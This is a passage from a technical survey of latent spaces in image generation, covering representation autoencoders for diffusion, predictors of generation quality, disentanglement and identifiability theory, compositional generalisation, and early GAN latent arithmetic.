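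Fine detail in the latents probably also makes generation harder. Giving each latent token more numbers lets an autoencoder keep more of the image, but the diffusion model then has more to learn. Shutkin and colleagues cite experiments by Yao, Yang and Wang in which this improved reconstruction (rFID) but worsened generation (gFID) when the diffusion model's training compute stayed the same. They also cite Skorokhodov and colleagues, who found unusually strong high-frequency patterns in the latents of modern autoencoders. Diffusion models generate coarse structure before detail, and these patterns may interfere with that order.

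Training the autoencoder simply to make the diffusion model's task easy doesn't work. The REPA-E paper found that passing the diffusion loss back into the autoencoder made the latents simpler and easier to denoise, but made the images worse. In the extreme case, an encoder could give every image the same latent, which would make denoising trivial. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the diffusion loss correlated only weakly with gFID across their autoencoders, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.34.

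### REPA and VA-VAE

Two methods improve generation by using features from a pretrained image encoder such as DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled photographs, and its features are useful for recognising objects.

REPA, short for representation alignment, applies these features to the diffusion model and leaves the latent space alone. Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026), in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, describe how it works. In a large diffusion transformer called SiT-XL, REPA takes the hidden state hₙ of each image patch n after the eighth layer. A small network g maps it to a prediction of yₙ, the feature that DINOv2 computes for the same patch of the clean image. Training minimises

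diffusion loss − λ · average over n of cos( yₙ, g(hₙ) )

where cos is the cosine similarity and λ sets the weight of the second term. The diffusion model receives a noisy latent, so its early layers have to work out what the image contains in order to match DINOv2. SiT-XL reached a gFID of 8.30 after 7 million training steps without REPA. With it, the model reached 7.90 after 400,000 steps and 5.90 after 4 million.

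REPA discards the network g after training, but Razavi and colleagues keep it and feed a summary of its output to the later layers during generation. This lowered gFID to 3.25 after 400,000 steps.

VA-VAE, developed by Yao, Yang and Wang, applies the same idea one stage earlier by adding a term to the autoencoder's loss that pulls the latents towards the features of a pretrained encoder. The latents stay compressed, but their arrangement changes before the diffusion model is trained on them. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, VA-VAE had a gFID of 4.29 after 80 passes through the training data (epochs), compared with 7.90 for REPA. The latents may not account for the whole difference, because the VA-VAE result also used an improved diffusion transformer.

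### Using a recognition network as the encoder

Zheng and colleagues went further and used the pretrained features themselves as the latent space. The encoder in their representation autoencoder (RAE) is a frozen DINOv2. They trained only the decoder, a vision transformer, to turn the features back into pixels, using a mix of pixel, perceptual and GAN losses.

The RAE experiments mainly use DINOv2-B, which represents an image as a 16 × 16 grid of tokens with 768 numbers each. The total of 196,608 numbers is the same as in a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels and 48 times that of Stable Diffusion's latent, so the RAE does not compress the image. The diffusion transformer still needs almost no extra compute, because its compute depends mainly on the number of tokens, which is 256 for both latents.

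The RAE had an rFID of 0.49, compared with 0.62 for SD-VAE, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion (lower is better), although many researchers had assumed that such features keep the meaning of an image and lose its details. The features also contain far more information about what is in the image. A linear probe, a single linear layer trained to name the object from the frozen latents, was right 84.5 per cent of the time on DINOv2 features and about 8 per cent on SD-VAE latents.

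Even so, the first attempt to generate in this space failed. After 80 epochs, the large transformer DiT-XL had a gFID of 23.08, compared with 7.13 on SD-VAE latents. The small DiT-S scored 215.76, compared with 51.74.

### The width theorem

A diffusion transformer maps each token of n numbers to a hidden vector of d numbers, processes it, and maps it back. If d is smaller than n, the outputs can fill at most d of the n dimensions. Zheng and colleagues trained their models by flow matching, a close relative of the noise prediction described earlier, which mixes a latent x with noise ε as

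xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

and trains the network to predict the velocity ε − x. The noise in this target varies in all n dimensions, so a narrow network has to miss part of it. The theorem puts a number on that part:

loss ≥ Σ λᵢ, summed over i = d + 1, …, n

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of ε − x, from largest to smallest. The noise alone contributes 1 to each eigenvalue. The loss per number is therefore at least (n − d)/n, however deep the network is and however long it trains.

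To test this, the team trained models on a single image, which any adequate network should be able to memorise. The results closely matched the theorem. For a model of width 384 on tokens of 768 numbers, the lowest possible loss is 0.50, and training ended at 0.52. For a width of 768 and tokens of 1,024 numbers, the limit is 0.25, and training ended at 0.27. Once the width equalled the token size, the loss fell below 0.04. Doubling the depth of a narrow model from 12 layers to 24 hardly helped.

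The theorem explains why DiT-S failed, but not DiT-XL, which has a width of 1,152 and met the condition from the start.

### From 23.08 to 1.13

Making the model wide enough was the first of three repairs. The second, a change to the noise schedule, solved most of DiT-XL's problem. When many numbers carry overlapping information, a network can combine them to recover the signal, so the same amount of noise hides less of a large latent than of a small one. A schedule designed for small latents therefore makes training too easy. Zheng and colleagues shifted each noise level t to

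t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √(m / 4,096)

where m is how many numbers the latent contains. For their RAE, α is √48, or about 6.9, so a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.87. This change alone improved DiT-XL's gFID from 23.08 to 4.81.

The third fix was to add random noise to the latents during decoder training, because the decoder had trained on clean latents but received slightly inaccurate ones from the diffusion model. This improved gFID to 4.28 but worsened rFID from 0.49 to 0.57. The noise in a variational autoencoder has the same smoothing effect.

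Adding a shallow but very wide module to the end of the diffusion transformer then lowered gFID to 2.16. On SD-VAE latents, the same module made gFID worse, from 7.13 to 11.70, so it seems useful only for large tokens. After 800 epochs, the full system reached a gFID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with a guidance method that pushes each prediction away from that of a smaller, barely trained model.

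These were the best scores in the comparison, but not by much. REPA-E, which trains a compressed autoencoder and a diffusion model together, reached 1.70 without guidance and 1.15 with it in the same number of epochs. The RAE had a clearer advantage early in training, scoring 2.16 after 80 epochs compared with 3.46 for REPA-E. The RAE's diffusion model was also somewhat larger, with 839 million parameters to REPA-E's 675 million.

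### The best reconstruction and the best generation

Zheng and colleagues also built RAEs from two other encoders: MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with captions. The table shows gFID for DiT-XL after 80 epochs, without the wide module. For the three RAEs, rFID was measured using decoders trained on clean latents, and gFID using decoders trained with noise.

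| Encoder | Linear-probe accuracy | rFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 8.0% | 0.62 | 7.13 |
| MAE | 68.0% | 0.16 | 8.38 |
| SigLIP2 | 79.1% | 0.53 | 4.93 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 4.28 |

MAE has by far the best reconstruction and the worst generation. Among the three pretrained encoders, gFID improves as linear-probe accuracy rises. But SD-VAE, with a linear-probe accuracy of 8 per cent, generates slightly better than MAE, with 68 per cent, so information about object classes can't be the whole explanation.

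Token size doesn't explain the result either. A 16 × 16 patch of raw colour pixels also has 768 numbers, and DiT-XL trained on such patches had a gFID of 51.09, or 30.56 with the wide module.

### Text-to-image models and later refinements

ImageNet, the photo collection behind these scores, has only 1,000 classes, so success there may not carry over to free-form text prompts. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an RAE using SigLIP-2 with the autoencoder of FLUX, a leading image generator. They trained diffusion transformers of 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters from scratch, and the RAE did better at every size. A 2.4-billion-parameter model using the RAE reached the same score 4.0 times faster on GenEval and 4.6 times faster on DPG-Bench, two tests of how well images match their prompts. When the team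 fine-tuned the models on a smaller high-quality dataset, those using the FLUX autoencoder overfitted badly after 64 epochs, while the RAE models were stable for 256.

Shifting the noise schedule remained essential at this scale. Without the shift, the GenEval score fell from 49.6 to 23.6. The other additions mattered less. The wide module added 11.2 points to the smallest model's score but little at 2.4 billion parameters and above, where the transformer is already much wider than the tokens. Training the decoder with noise made a negligible difference by the end.

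FLUX still reconstructs images better, with an rFID of 0.288 on ImageNet compared with 0.435. The gap is larger for images of written text, at 0.638 compared with 1.621, even after Tong and colleagues added such images to the decoder's training data. GenEval and DPG-Bench measure whether the requested content is present, so their scores may not reflect this weakness.

The difference in reconstruction is clearer in PSNR. *DC-SAE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.20 for the RAE and 27.96 for VA-VAE, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 11 and 4 per cent of the brightness range. To reduce this error, the paper adds a second encoder, trained from scratch on pixels, alongside the frozen one. In a test at stronger compression, with a quarter as many tokens, gFID after 80 epochs was 7.15 with the semantic features alone, 11.04 with the pixel features alone and 4.27 with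 both, so the two kinds of latent seem to complement each other.

Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, compressed the 256 DINOv2 tokens into 32 tokens of 128 numbers each, or 4,096 numbers in total, the same as Stable Diffusion's latent. A DiT-XL trained on this latent had a gFID of 1.85 with guidance and needed about an eighth as much computation per step as the full features require. Calvo-González and Fleuret call the results preliminary, but this is good evidence that the benefit of DINOv2 features doesn't depend on a very large latent.

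### Predicting generation quality in advance

Training a diffusion model for every candidate autoencoder is expensive, so several groups have looked for a property of the latents that predicts gFID.

Xu and colleagues propose a small change to rFID. For each image, they find the nearest neighbour of its latent, decode the point halfway between the two, and compute the FID of the resulting images. This interpolated FID (iFID) had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with gFID. As they moved the decoded point from the original latent to the midpoint, the correlation for their larger model rose from −0.06 to 0.89. They tuned the method on the same 13 autoencoders they tested it on, which probably inflates the correlations, but a simpler version still had a correlation of 0.78.

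The theory behind iFID builds on the empirical denoiser, the ideal solution that only copies training images. At low noise, only the two training latents nearest to a point have much influence on this denoiser. Xu and colleagues show that the region where imperfectly trained models tend to place samples then lies close to the line through those two latents. If images decoded from that line look real, generated images probably will too.

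Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing in the Right Space*, ran a more controlled study at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They trained 86 autoencoders in three families, with similar reconstruction quality within each family, and tested the largest family with four diffusion models. Their own predictor measures how often flow matching gives the network contradictory targets. Two different pairs of image and noise can produce the same mixture xₜ but require different velocities, and the network can output only the average. If the latents of a class follow a Gaussian whose covariance has eigenvalues λᵢ, the error that no network can remove is

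(π/2) · Σᵢ √λᵢ

For example, two directions with variance 1 each give an error of 3.14. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but the error falls to about 2.66. The error is therefore lower when latents vary little within a class and mostly along a few directions. An encoder that gave all dogs the same latent would have zero error for that class, so the measure is useful only for comparing autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well.

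Its correlation with gFID was 0.87 across the main family of 43 autoencoders, which means it explained 76 per cent of the variation in gFID. Two other measures together explained 91 per cent: how often neighbouring latents belong to the same class, and whether patches of the same object are more alike than patches of object and background. However, 33 of the 43 autoencoders had been trained to match a pretrained encoder, so the sample may overstate the importance of class information.

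Zhong and colleagues found iFID much less reliable, although it did well in one of the smaller families. They suggest this is because iFID partly measures reconstruction quality, which they had deliberately kept almost constant. If so, iFID may be better for choosing among very different autoencoders, while Zhong and colleagues' measures may be better for refining one design. The studies also disagree about smooth latents. Zhong and colleagues found that weaker high-frequency patterns were associated with better generation, but in Xu and colleagues' sample, the autoencoders that did best on a related smoothness loss tended to generate worse.

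Gu, Mardani and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry*, start from the error of the best possible denoiser. For a latent of k numbers and noise of variance τ, this error grows with the noise at the rate

k − 2τI + τ²R

The Fisher information I is the average squared length of the score, the vector that points from a noisy latent towards more probable ones. R is the rate at which I falls as noise increases, and it is large when the score changes sharply between nearby points. Gu and colleagues prove that, within small neighbourhoods, if an encoder stretches or bends the data only slightly, R also changes only slightly, apart from the effect of having fewer dimensions.

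Gu and colleagues compared I and R on toy data, on face photographs and across five ImageNet models. Of the five, the two RAE models had the best FIDs (2.37 and 2.43), and their I and R curves were closest to those of JiT, a model that works directly on pixels. The other two latent models had lower I and R but worse FIDs, even though the theory treats a large R as a source of difficulty. In these results, better FIDs went with curves closer to the pixel model's rather than with a low R. Some of that closeness may reflect size, since the original RAE's latent has as many numbers as the image. Both quantities were estimated from trained diffusion models, so the method can't yet screen autoencoders without that training.

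### Diffusion directly in pixels

Removing the autoencoder also avoids the conflict between reconstruction and generation. A pixel-space model needs only one stage of training, and no decoder limits the detail in its images. The difference in quality between pixel and latent models has become small, though the compute that pixel models need is another common objection to them. In Zheng and colleagues' tables, the pixel model SiD2 has a guided gFID of 1.38 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, better than the standard latent models DiT (2.27) and SiT (2.06) but not as good as the RAE (1.13). In Gu and colleagues' tests, the pixel model JiT had an FID of 3.17, ahead of REPA-E at 3.50 and behind both RAE models.

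These results also show that Zheng and colleagues' pixel experiment, which had a gFID of 51.09, was a weak baseline. It tested one architecture for 80 epochs, and other designs do far better. The amount of computation some of them need is still an objection. Calvo-González and Fleuret note that SiD2 favours computationally heavy designs, and its result took 1,280 epochs.

The width theorem need not be an obstacle in pixel space either. The width limit comes mostly from noise in the velocity target, so it nearly disappears if the network predicts the clean image and the data vary mainly in a few directions. Calvo-González and Fleuret found that, in small pixel patches, 21 of 588 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance. DINOv2 features need 594 of 768 directions to account for the same share.

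### Are these spaces easier to edit?

The comparisons above measure reconstruction, image quality and agreement with prompts, so they give only indirect evidence about editing, though some of it is encouraging. If a linear probe can predict a property from the latents, examples with and without that property probably have different means, and the difference between those means is a candidate direction for editing. Xu and colleagues also decode realistic images from midpoints between neighbouring RAE latents, so the decoder may also handle moderate edits.

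Reading a property from a latent is easier than changing it without changing anything else. DINOv2 also learned to ignore some changes, such as shifts in colour, so its features may offer little control over them. Editing an existing photograph requires encoding and decoding it, and the RAE, with a PSNR of about 19, would visibly alter the picture even without an edit.

Researchers could run a direct test by using the same labelled photographs to find a direction for the same property in SD-VAE and DINOv2 latents. They could then adjust the edit strengths until the property changed equally in both, and measure how much the rest of each picture changed.

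## Does separating the factors of variation give control and new combinations?

In a disentangled latent space, a user could change the smile in a picture without changing hair length or lighting. Researchers also hoped that disentanglement would let models generate new combinations. For example, coloured digits with 10 shapes, 4 digit colours and 4 background colours have 160 possible combinations but only 18 values to learn. A network that learned the values separately might generate combinations it had never seen.

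Separating the factors of variation gives control over what a model generates, under conditions that researchers can now state fairly exactly, but it does not by itself produce new combinations of those factors.

### β-VAE and InfoGAN

Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, changed the variational autoencoder by a single number. Their model maximises

E[ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

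usually with β above 1. The reason for a large β is that the KL term, averaged over all images, splits in two:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much information the code contains about the image, and q(z) is the distribution of codes pooled over all images. A large β therefore makes the encoder keep less information about each image and pushes the pooled codes towards a Gaussian with independent coordinates. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that this loss of information makes reconstructions worse. Two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise only the dependence between coordinates.

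*InfoGAN* (2016) pursues the same goal in a GAN. Its generator receives a short code c alongside the noise z. An ordinary GAN could ignore c, so InfoGAN rewards mutual information between c and the image:

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) − λ · I( c; G(z, c) )

where V is the usual GAN value. The exact mutual information is intractable, so an extra network Q guesses c from the image, and training raises a lower bound:

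I( c; G(z, c) ) ≥ E[ log Q(c | x) ] + H(c)

For a code with ten equally likely values, the entropy H(c) is log 10, or about 2.30. If the generator's output doesn't depend on c, the best Q can do is give the right value a probability of 0.1, and the bound is 0. If Q gives it 0.9, the bound rises to about 2.20. On handwritten digits, InfoGAN separated digit shape from writing style, according to *Mutual information maximizing quantum generative adversarial networks* (2023).

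### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores for disentanglement in 2018: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). The scores require data with known factors. A researcher trains a predictor of each factor from the latent coordinates and records Rᵢⱼ, the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. The disentanglement of coordinate i is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), with Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

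where H is the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of R, so it is high when a single coordinate captures a factor. Informativeness measures how well the whole latent vector predicts the factors.

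For example, suppose two coordinates respond only to smile, both equally, and a third responds only to hair length. Disentanglement is a perfect 1. Completeness is also 1 for hair length, but only 0.37 for smile, because a user would have to move two coordinates to change the smile fully. If one coordinate controlled both properties and the others did nothing, completeness would be 1 and disentanglement 0.

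*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connected the scores to identifiability theory and added a measure of how easily a simple predictor can use the representation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applied the scores to features that interpretability methods find inside networks.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Neither β-VAE nor InfoGAN has information about which properties people care about. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled examples without assumptions about both the model and the data.

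The simplest case has two factors, smile s and hair length h, that are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (s + h)/√2 and v = (h − s)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that rotates them back before drawing the face generates the same images with the same probabilities. But raising u by 1 adds 0.71 to both smile (s) and hair length (h). No number of images is enough to determine whether s and h or u and v are the real factors, so a method that recovers one pair will be wrong if the other pair is the real one.

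The full proof extends this to any set of independent factors with a density. A map T converts each factor to a standard Gaussian, a rotation A with no zero entries mixes them, and the inverse of T restores the original distribution:

f(z) = T⁻¹( A · T(z) )

Every new coordinate now depends on every old one, and there are infinitely many such rotations.

Disentanglement may still be possible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, and that some models may naturally favour the right solution. For example, a standard VAE encoder has a separate standard deviation for each coordinate, so the distribution it outputs can be stretched along the coordinate axes but not tilted. This favours some rotations over others, though not necessarily the one a person would choose.

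Locatello and colleagues then tested how well such preferences work. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven toy-like datasets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each. Method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the rest, and its effect was often large enough for a model with poor settings to outscore one with good settings.

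Without labels, there was also no reliable way to identify the good runs. Reconstruction error and similar quantities did not consistently track disentanglement. Settings that had scored best on another dataset matched or beat randomly chosen ones 59.3 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

Models that were more disentangled did not reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task either. This is weak evidence against disentanglement, since few of the models achieved it consistently.

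### What makes the factors identifiable

A method is identifiable if, with enough data, it recovers the true factors up to their order and scale. The rotation argument depends on u and v having the same distribution as s and h, so extra information can help if it distinguishes the two pairs, even if it doesn't name any factor.

One kind of extra information is an auxiliary variable, such as the time of a recording or the collection a photo came from. Suppose smile has variance 1 and hair length variance 4 in one collection, and the reverse in another. The true factors are independent in both collections, but the covariance of u and v is half the difference between the two variances, which is 1.5 in the first collection and −1.5 in the second. The two covariances cancel in the pooled data, but a method that is given each photo's collection can rule out u and v as the true factors. Data from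 several environments help in the same way, but only if the environments change the factors differently, so doubling both variances would not help.

Paired data can also be used to find the true coordinates. If two photos of the same person differ only in the smile, by 1 unit, the difference is (1, 0) in the true coordinates and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated ones. A method that minimizes the number of non-zero values in the difference, making the change as sparse as possible, will therefore recover the true coordinates.

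### From identifiability to steering vectors

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, used paired data and sparsity to prove a theorem about steering language models. They assume the linear representation hypothesis in a strong form. The activation for a text is z = A·c, where c lists the values of all its concepts and each column of A is the direction of one concept. For two texts, the difference is

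δz = A · δc

and only the concepts that differ contribute to it. In one of their examples, two descriptions of a frame differ in colour, texture and attractiveness but not in shape. Nobody has to label which concepts changed.

The autoencoder works on these differences instead of on the activations themselves. Its encoder r and decoder q are linear maps with offsets, and training minimises

E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖², subject to E‖r(δz)‖₀ ≤ k

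where ‖·‖₀ counts non-zero entries and k is the average number of concepts that really change. In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace the count with a sum of absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

The theorem has three main conditions besides linearity:

- The directions of the varying concepts must be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
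- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change every other concept. Two concepts that always change together can't be separated.
- The sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

Under these conditions, each decoder column is the direction of exactly one concept, up to scale. Adding the column to an activation gives the activation of a text in which only that concept has changed, so the column is a valid steering vector. In the proof, perfect reconstruction recovers the directions up to an unknown mixing. Sparsity rules out the mixing, because any mixing increases the average number of non-zero entries. A researcher still has to try each column to learn which concept it changes.

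Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. The table gives the correlation between learned coordinates and labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect. GemmaScope is a collection of sparse autoencoders trained on much more text, and the linear probe uses the labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
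| Language of a word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest for correlated concepts, which ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to mix. On the behaviours that matter most for safety, the gain is small and using labels works far better. A direction for translating English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

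The theorem shows that a single-concept direction can be found without labels, but better identification does not always mean better steering. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, steering accuracy rose even though the correlation with labelled concepts fell substantially. They measured steering accuracy by how closely the vector pointed in the direction of the real change in activations. Their only test on generated text counted gendered pronouns.

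### A decoder that overlays remembered images

Compositional generalisation means producing correct outputs for combinations of familiar factors that never occurred together in training. According to Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Montero and colleagues concluded in 2021 and 2022 that this ability was largely unrelated to how disentangled a model was. A model could fail to generalise in this way because its encoder separates the factors imperfectly or because its decoder misuses them. Liang and colleagues isolated the decoder by removing the encoder and supplying perfectly separated factors.

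Their network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw a Gaussian bump (a soft round spot) at that position in a 28 × 28 image. The training set leaves out positions in a large central square, so every x and every y occurs in training, but the pairs inside the square do not. Separate units receive x and y, and the team tried several ways of encoding them, including one number per coordinate and a vector of 28 numbers per coordinate.

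All the networks failed in most of the missing square, usually by drawing several bumps instead of one. The extra bumps lined up with the requested x or the requested y. The output was approximately

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average of the seen y) + D(average of the seen x, y)

so the decoder was overlaying remembered images that shared one coordinate with the request. The correct bump lies where x and y meet, which this method can't produce.

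To see where the separation disappears, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activations respond to small changes in x and y. From the layer's Jacobian J they computed g = JᵀJ and the score

1 − |gₓᵧ| / ( |gₓₓ| + |gᵧᵧ| )

If x and y change the activations in perpendicular directions, gₓᵧ is 0 and the score is 1. If x and y change the activations in the same direction by the same amount, the score is 0.5, its lowest possible value. The score fell gradually through the layers, and the representation became badly distorted, especially in the missing region. The score fell more sharply in shallow networks that received only two numbers, probably because they had to expand those numbers into a full image in fewer steps.

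But distortion can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the team trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. The internal representation stayed smooth, but at the missing angles the network still drew a blend of the images at 160 and 200 degrees.

Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) had earlier found related problems in diffusion models that had seen the whole image area. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, they trained a model on bumps spaced ten times more finely in x than in y. The model was generally more accurate in y, although it should have been more accurate in x if it had learned the coordinates separately. The quality of the two representations also rose and fell together.

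### Rendering each factor into pixel space

Liang, Qian and colleagues found two ways to repair the decoder. Both make the network turn each factor into an image before combining them.

The first changes the architecture. Each value of x and each value of y gets its own 28 × 28 matrix, and training penalises matrices that need many independent patterns or whose patterns vary much from one entry to the next. The matrix for each x became a vertical stripe and the matrix for each y a horizontal one, and the network could then draw bumps in regions missing from training. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on new ones.

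The second repair adds images of single stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses when given a new pair of coordinates. After training on some bumps as well, it drew a single bump where the stripes meet, even in the missing region. Adding stripes also greatly reduced the number of images needed to place 90 per cent of bumps correctly in an N × N image. That number grew roughly as N³ for a network trained only on bumps, but fell to about 2N stripes and 7N bumps when stripes were included, or roughly 250 images at N = 28.

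This repair is unusually easy for this task, because the factors are positions in the image and a stripe shows one position. Liang and colleagues present the two methods as promising directions, not as a general solution.

### Concept graphs

Diffusion models have done better on some other combinations. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on drawings that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The eight combinations form the corners of a cube, which they call a concept graph, and corners joined by an edge differ in one attribute. The training set covered one corner and its three neighbours. Of the other four corners, three differ from the nearest training example in one attribute, and the fourth differs in two.

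The model learned all eight. Combinations one step away appeared around the 20th pass through the data, and the one two steps away appeared suddenly around the 40th. The sudden appearance follows from needing every attribute to be right at once. If each of n abilities has probability p of appearing at each training step, the chance of having them all after t steps is

( 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ )ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the model has a given ability after 20 steps with probability 0.64, but has all three with probability 0.26. After 60 steps, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.87.

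The same model failed when trained on a different choice of four corners. In that training set, small objects appeared only as blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations didn't fix this failure. On CelebA photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as attributes, the order of learning was mostly the same, with one exception that Okawa and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between women and men in the data.

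### Local conditions

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested whether models trained to draw simple 3D shapes at requested locations could draw more objects than any training image contained. The three basic versions differed only in how they received the locations. Two further versions used an architecture in which each pixel could depend only on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. The table gives the largest number of objects each version could draw with at least some success.

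| How the model receives locations | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one random object | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, locality enforced | 9 | 10 |
| List, locality enforced | 9 | not tested |

Enforcing locality even let a model trained on single objects draw five objects. This is strong evidence that locality causes the improvement, because the training images and the requests stayed the same for the one-object grid.

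Bradley also proves why locality should help. Suppose each condition cⱼ controls its own set of pixels Mⱼ, and these sets don't overlap:

p(x | c₁, …, cₖ) = p(x outside all Mⱼ) · Πⱼ p(x in Mⱼ | cⱼ)

A distribution has this form exactly when the ideal denoiser for each pixel uses only the pixels in the same set and the condition that controls them. Adding a fourth object then means adding one more patch, which the model can already draw. Kamb and Ganguli used a local denoiser to explain how a model can form a new mosaic of patches without any conditions, and this result extends their explanation to generation with conditions.

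Style and content don't occupy separate pixels, so Bradley looked for a similar separation in the internal features of SDXL, a large text-to-image model. If the theory applied exactly, the average effects of different concepts would be perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. The measured similarities were 0.41 to 0.47 within a category, such as two animals, and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 in the features and 1.42 in the pixels, so the features are at best slightly more separated. SDXL also rarely placed three named animals in the requested positions.

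### Composition at test time

Researchers can also guide a model after training. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) start from one image of an unseen combination, the query. They add different amounts of noise to copies of it and follow the diffusion model's score uphill from each noisy copy to a peak in the probability of images. Each peak is a clean prototype that may share the query's digit, colour or background. They select the prototypes that best explain different parts of the query, describe each as a Gaussian, and multiply the Gaussians. The product then guides the diffusion model in place of a prompt.

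Wang and colleagues tested this on the 160 coloured digits, with 40 combinations missing from training, and on CelebA, with 23 of 74 combinations missing. They compared the generated images with other real images of the same unseen combination. The F1 score in the table is high only if the samples are both realistic and varied.

| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest combination seen in training | 6.5% | 1.5% |
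| Query image plus fixed random variation | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Product of prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Product of prototypes, then light fine-tuning | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The result on digits is impressive. On faces, the product of prototypes beat the simple query baseline on FID (140.3 against 147.5) and on the share of realistic samples (74.5 against 48.2 per cent). But its samples were less varied, so its F1 score exceeded the baseline's only after fine-tuning, which worsened its FID to 160.1. The test is also easier than those of Okawa and Bradley, because the model receives a picture of the combination it must produce. The results show that the model's learned distribution contains parts that are useful for unseen combinations, but not that the model would combine them from a description.

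### Conditions for new combinations

Separating the inputs isn't enough to make a model succeed. Liang and colleagues' decoder received x and y through separate units, and Bradley's list gave each object's exact coordinates, yet both models failed. Constraining how each factor affects the output helped in both cases. In the bump task, each coordinate had to produce its own stripe, and in Bradley's models, each request could affect only its own part of the picture.

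The training data also matter, but no simple rule covers all the results. Okawa and colleagues' model succeeded when the training set showed each attribute changing on its own, and failed when size never changed on its own. The bump dataset contains many pairs of images that differ only in x, yet the decoder still failed. That decoder had to handle 28 positions along each axis, compared with two values per attribute in Okawa and colleagues' task, and changing a position moves the bump to different pixels. Neither study tests whether these differences explain the different results.

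Combining parts seems easiest when they occupy different areas of the image, and harder when they affect the same pixels, as age and lighting do in a portrait. A picture can't show age without a face, so these properties have no equivalent of the stripes. The closest substitute is probably a pair of portraits that differ in age and little else. The sparse shift theorem relies on pairs like this to find a direction for a single concept, so collecting them could help with both control and new combinations.

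## How were directions found in the latent spaces of GANs?

Researchers developed most methods for finding directions in latent spaces between 2015 and 2021, while working on GANs. GANs were convenient for this research because a single vector determines nearly everything in the image, and researchers can generate as many images as they need and know the exact vector for each. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the leading image generators. Some methods need labelled images, some need no labels, and the latest need only a text prompt.

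### Arithmetic with faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on about 350,000 faces cropped from web photos. They knew that with word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and they tried the same arithmetic on the codes of generated faces. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) gives one of their examples, in which "man with glasses" minus "man without glasses" plus "woman without glasses" produces a woman with glasses.

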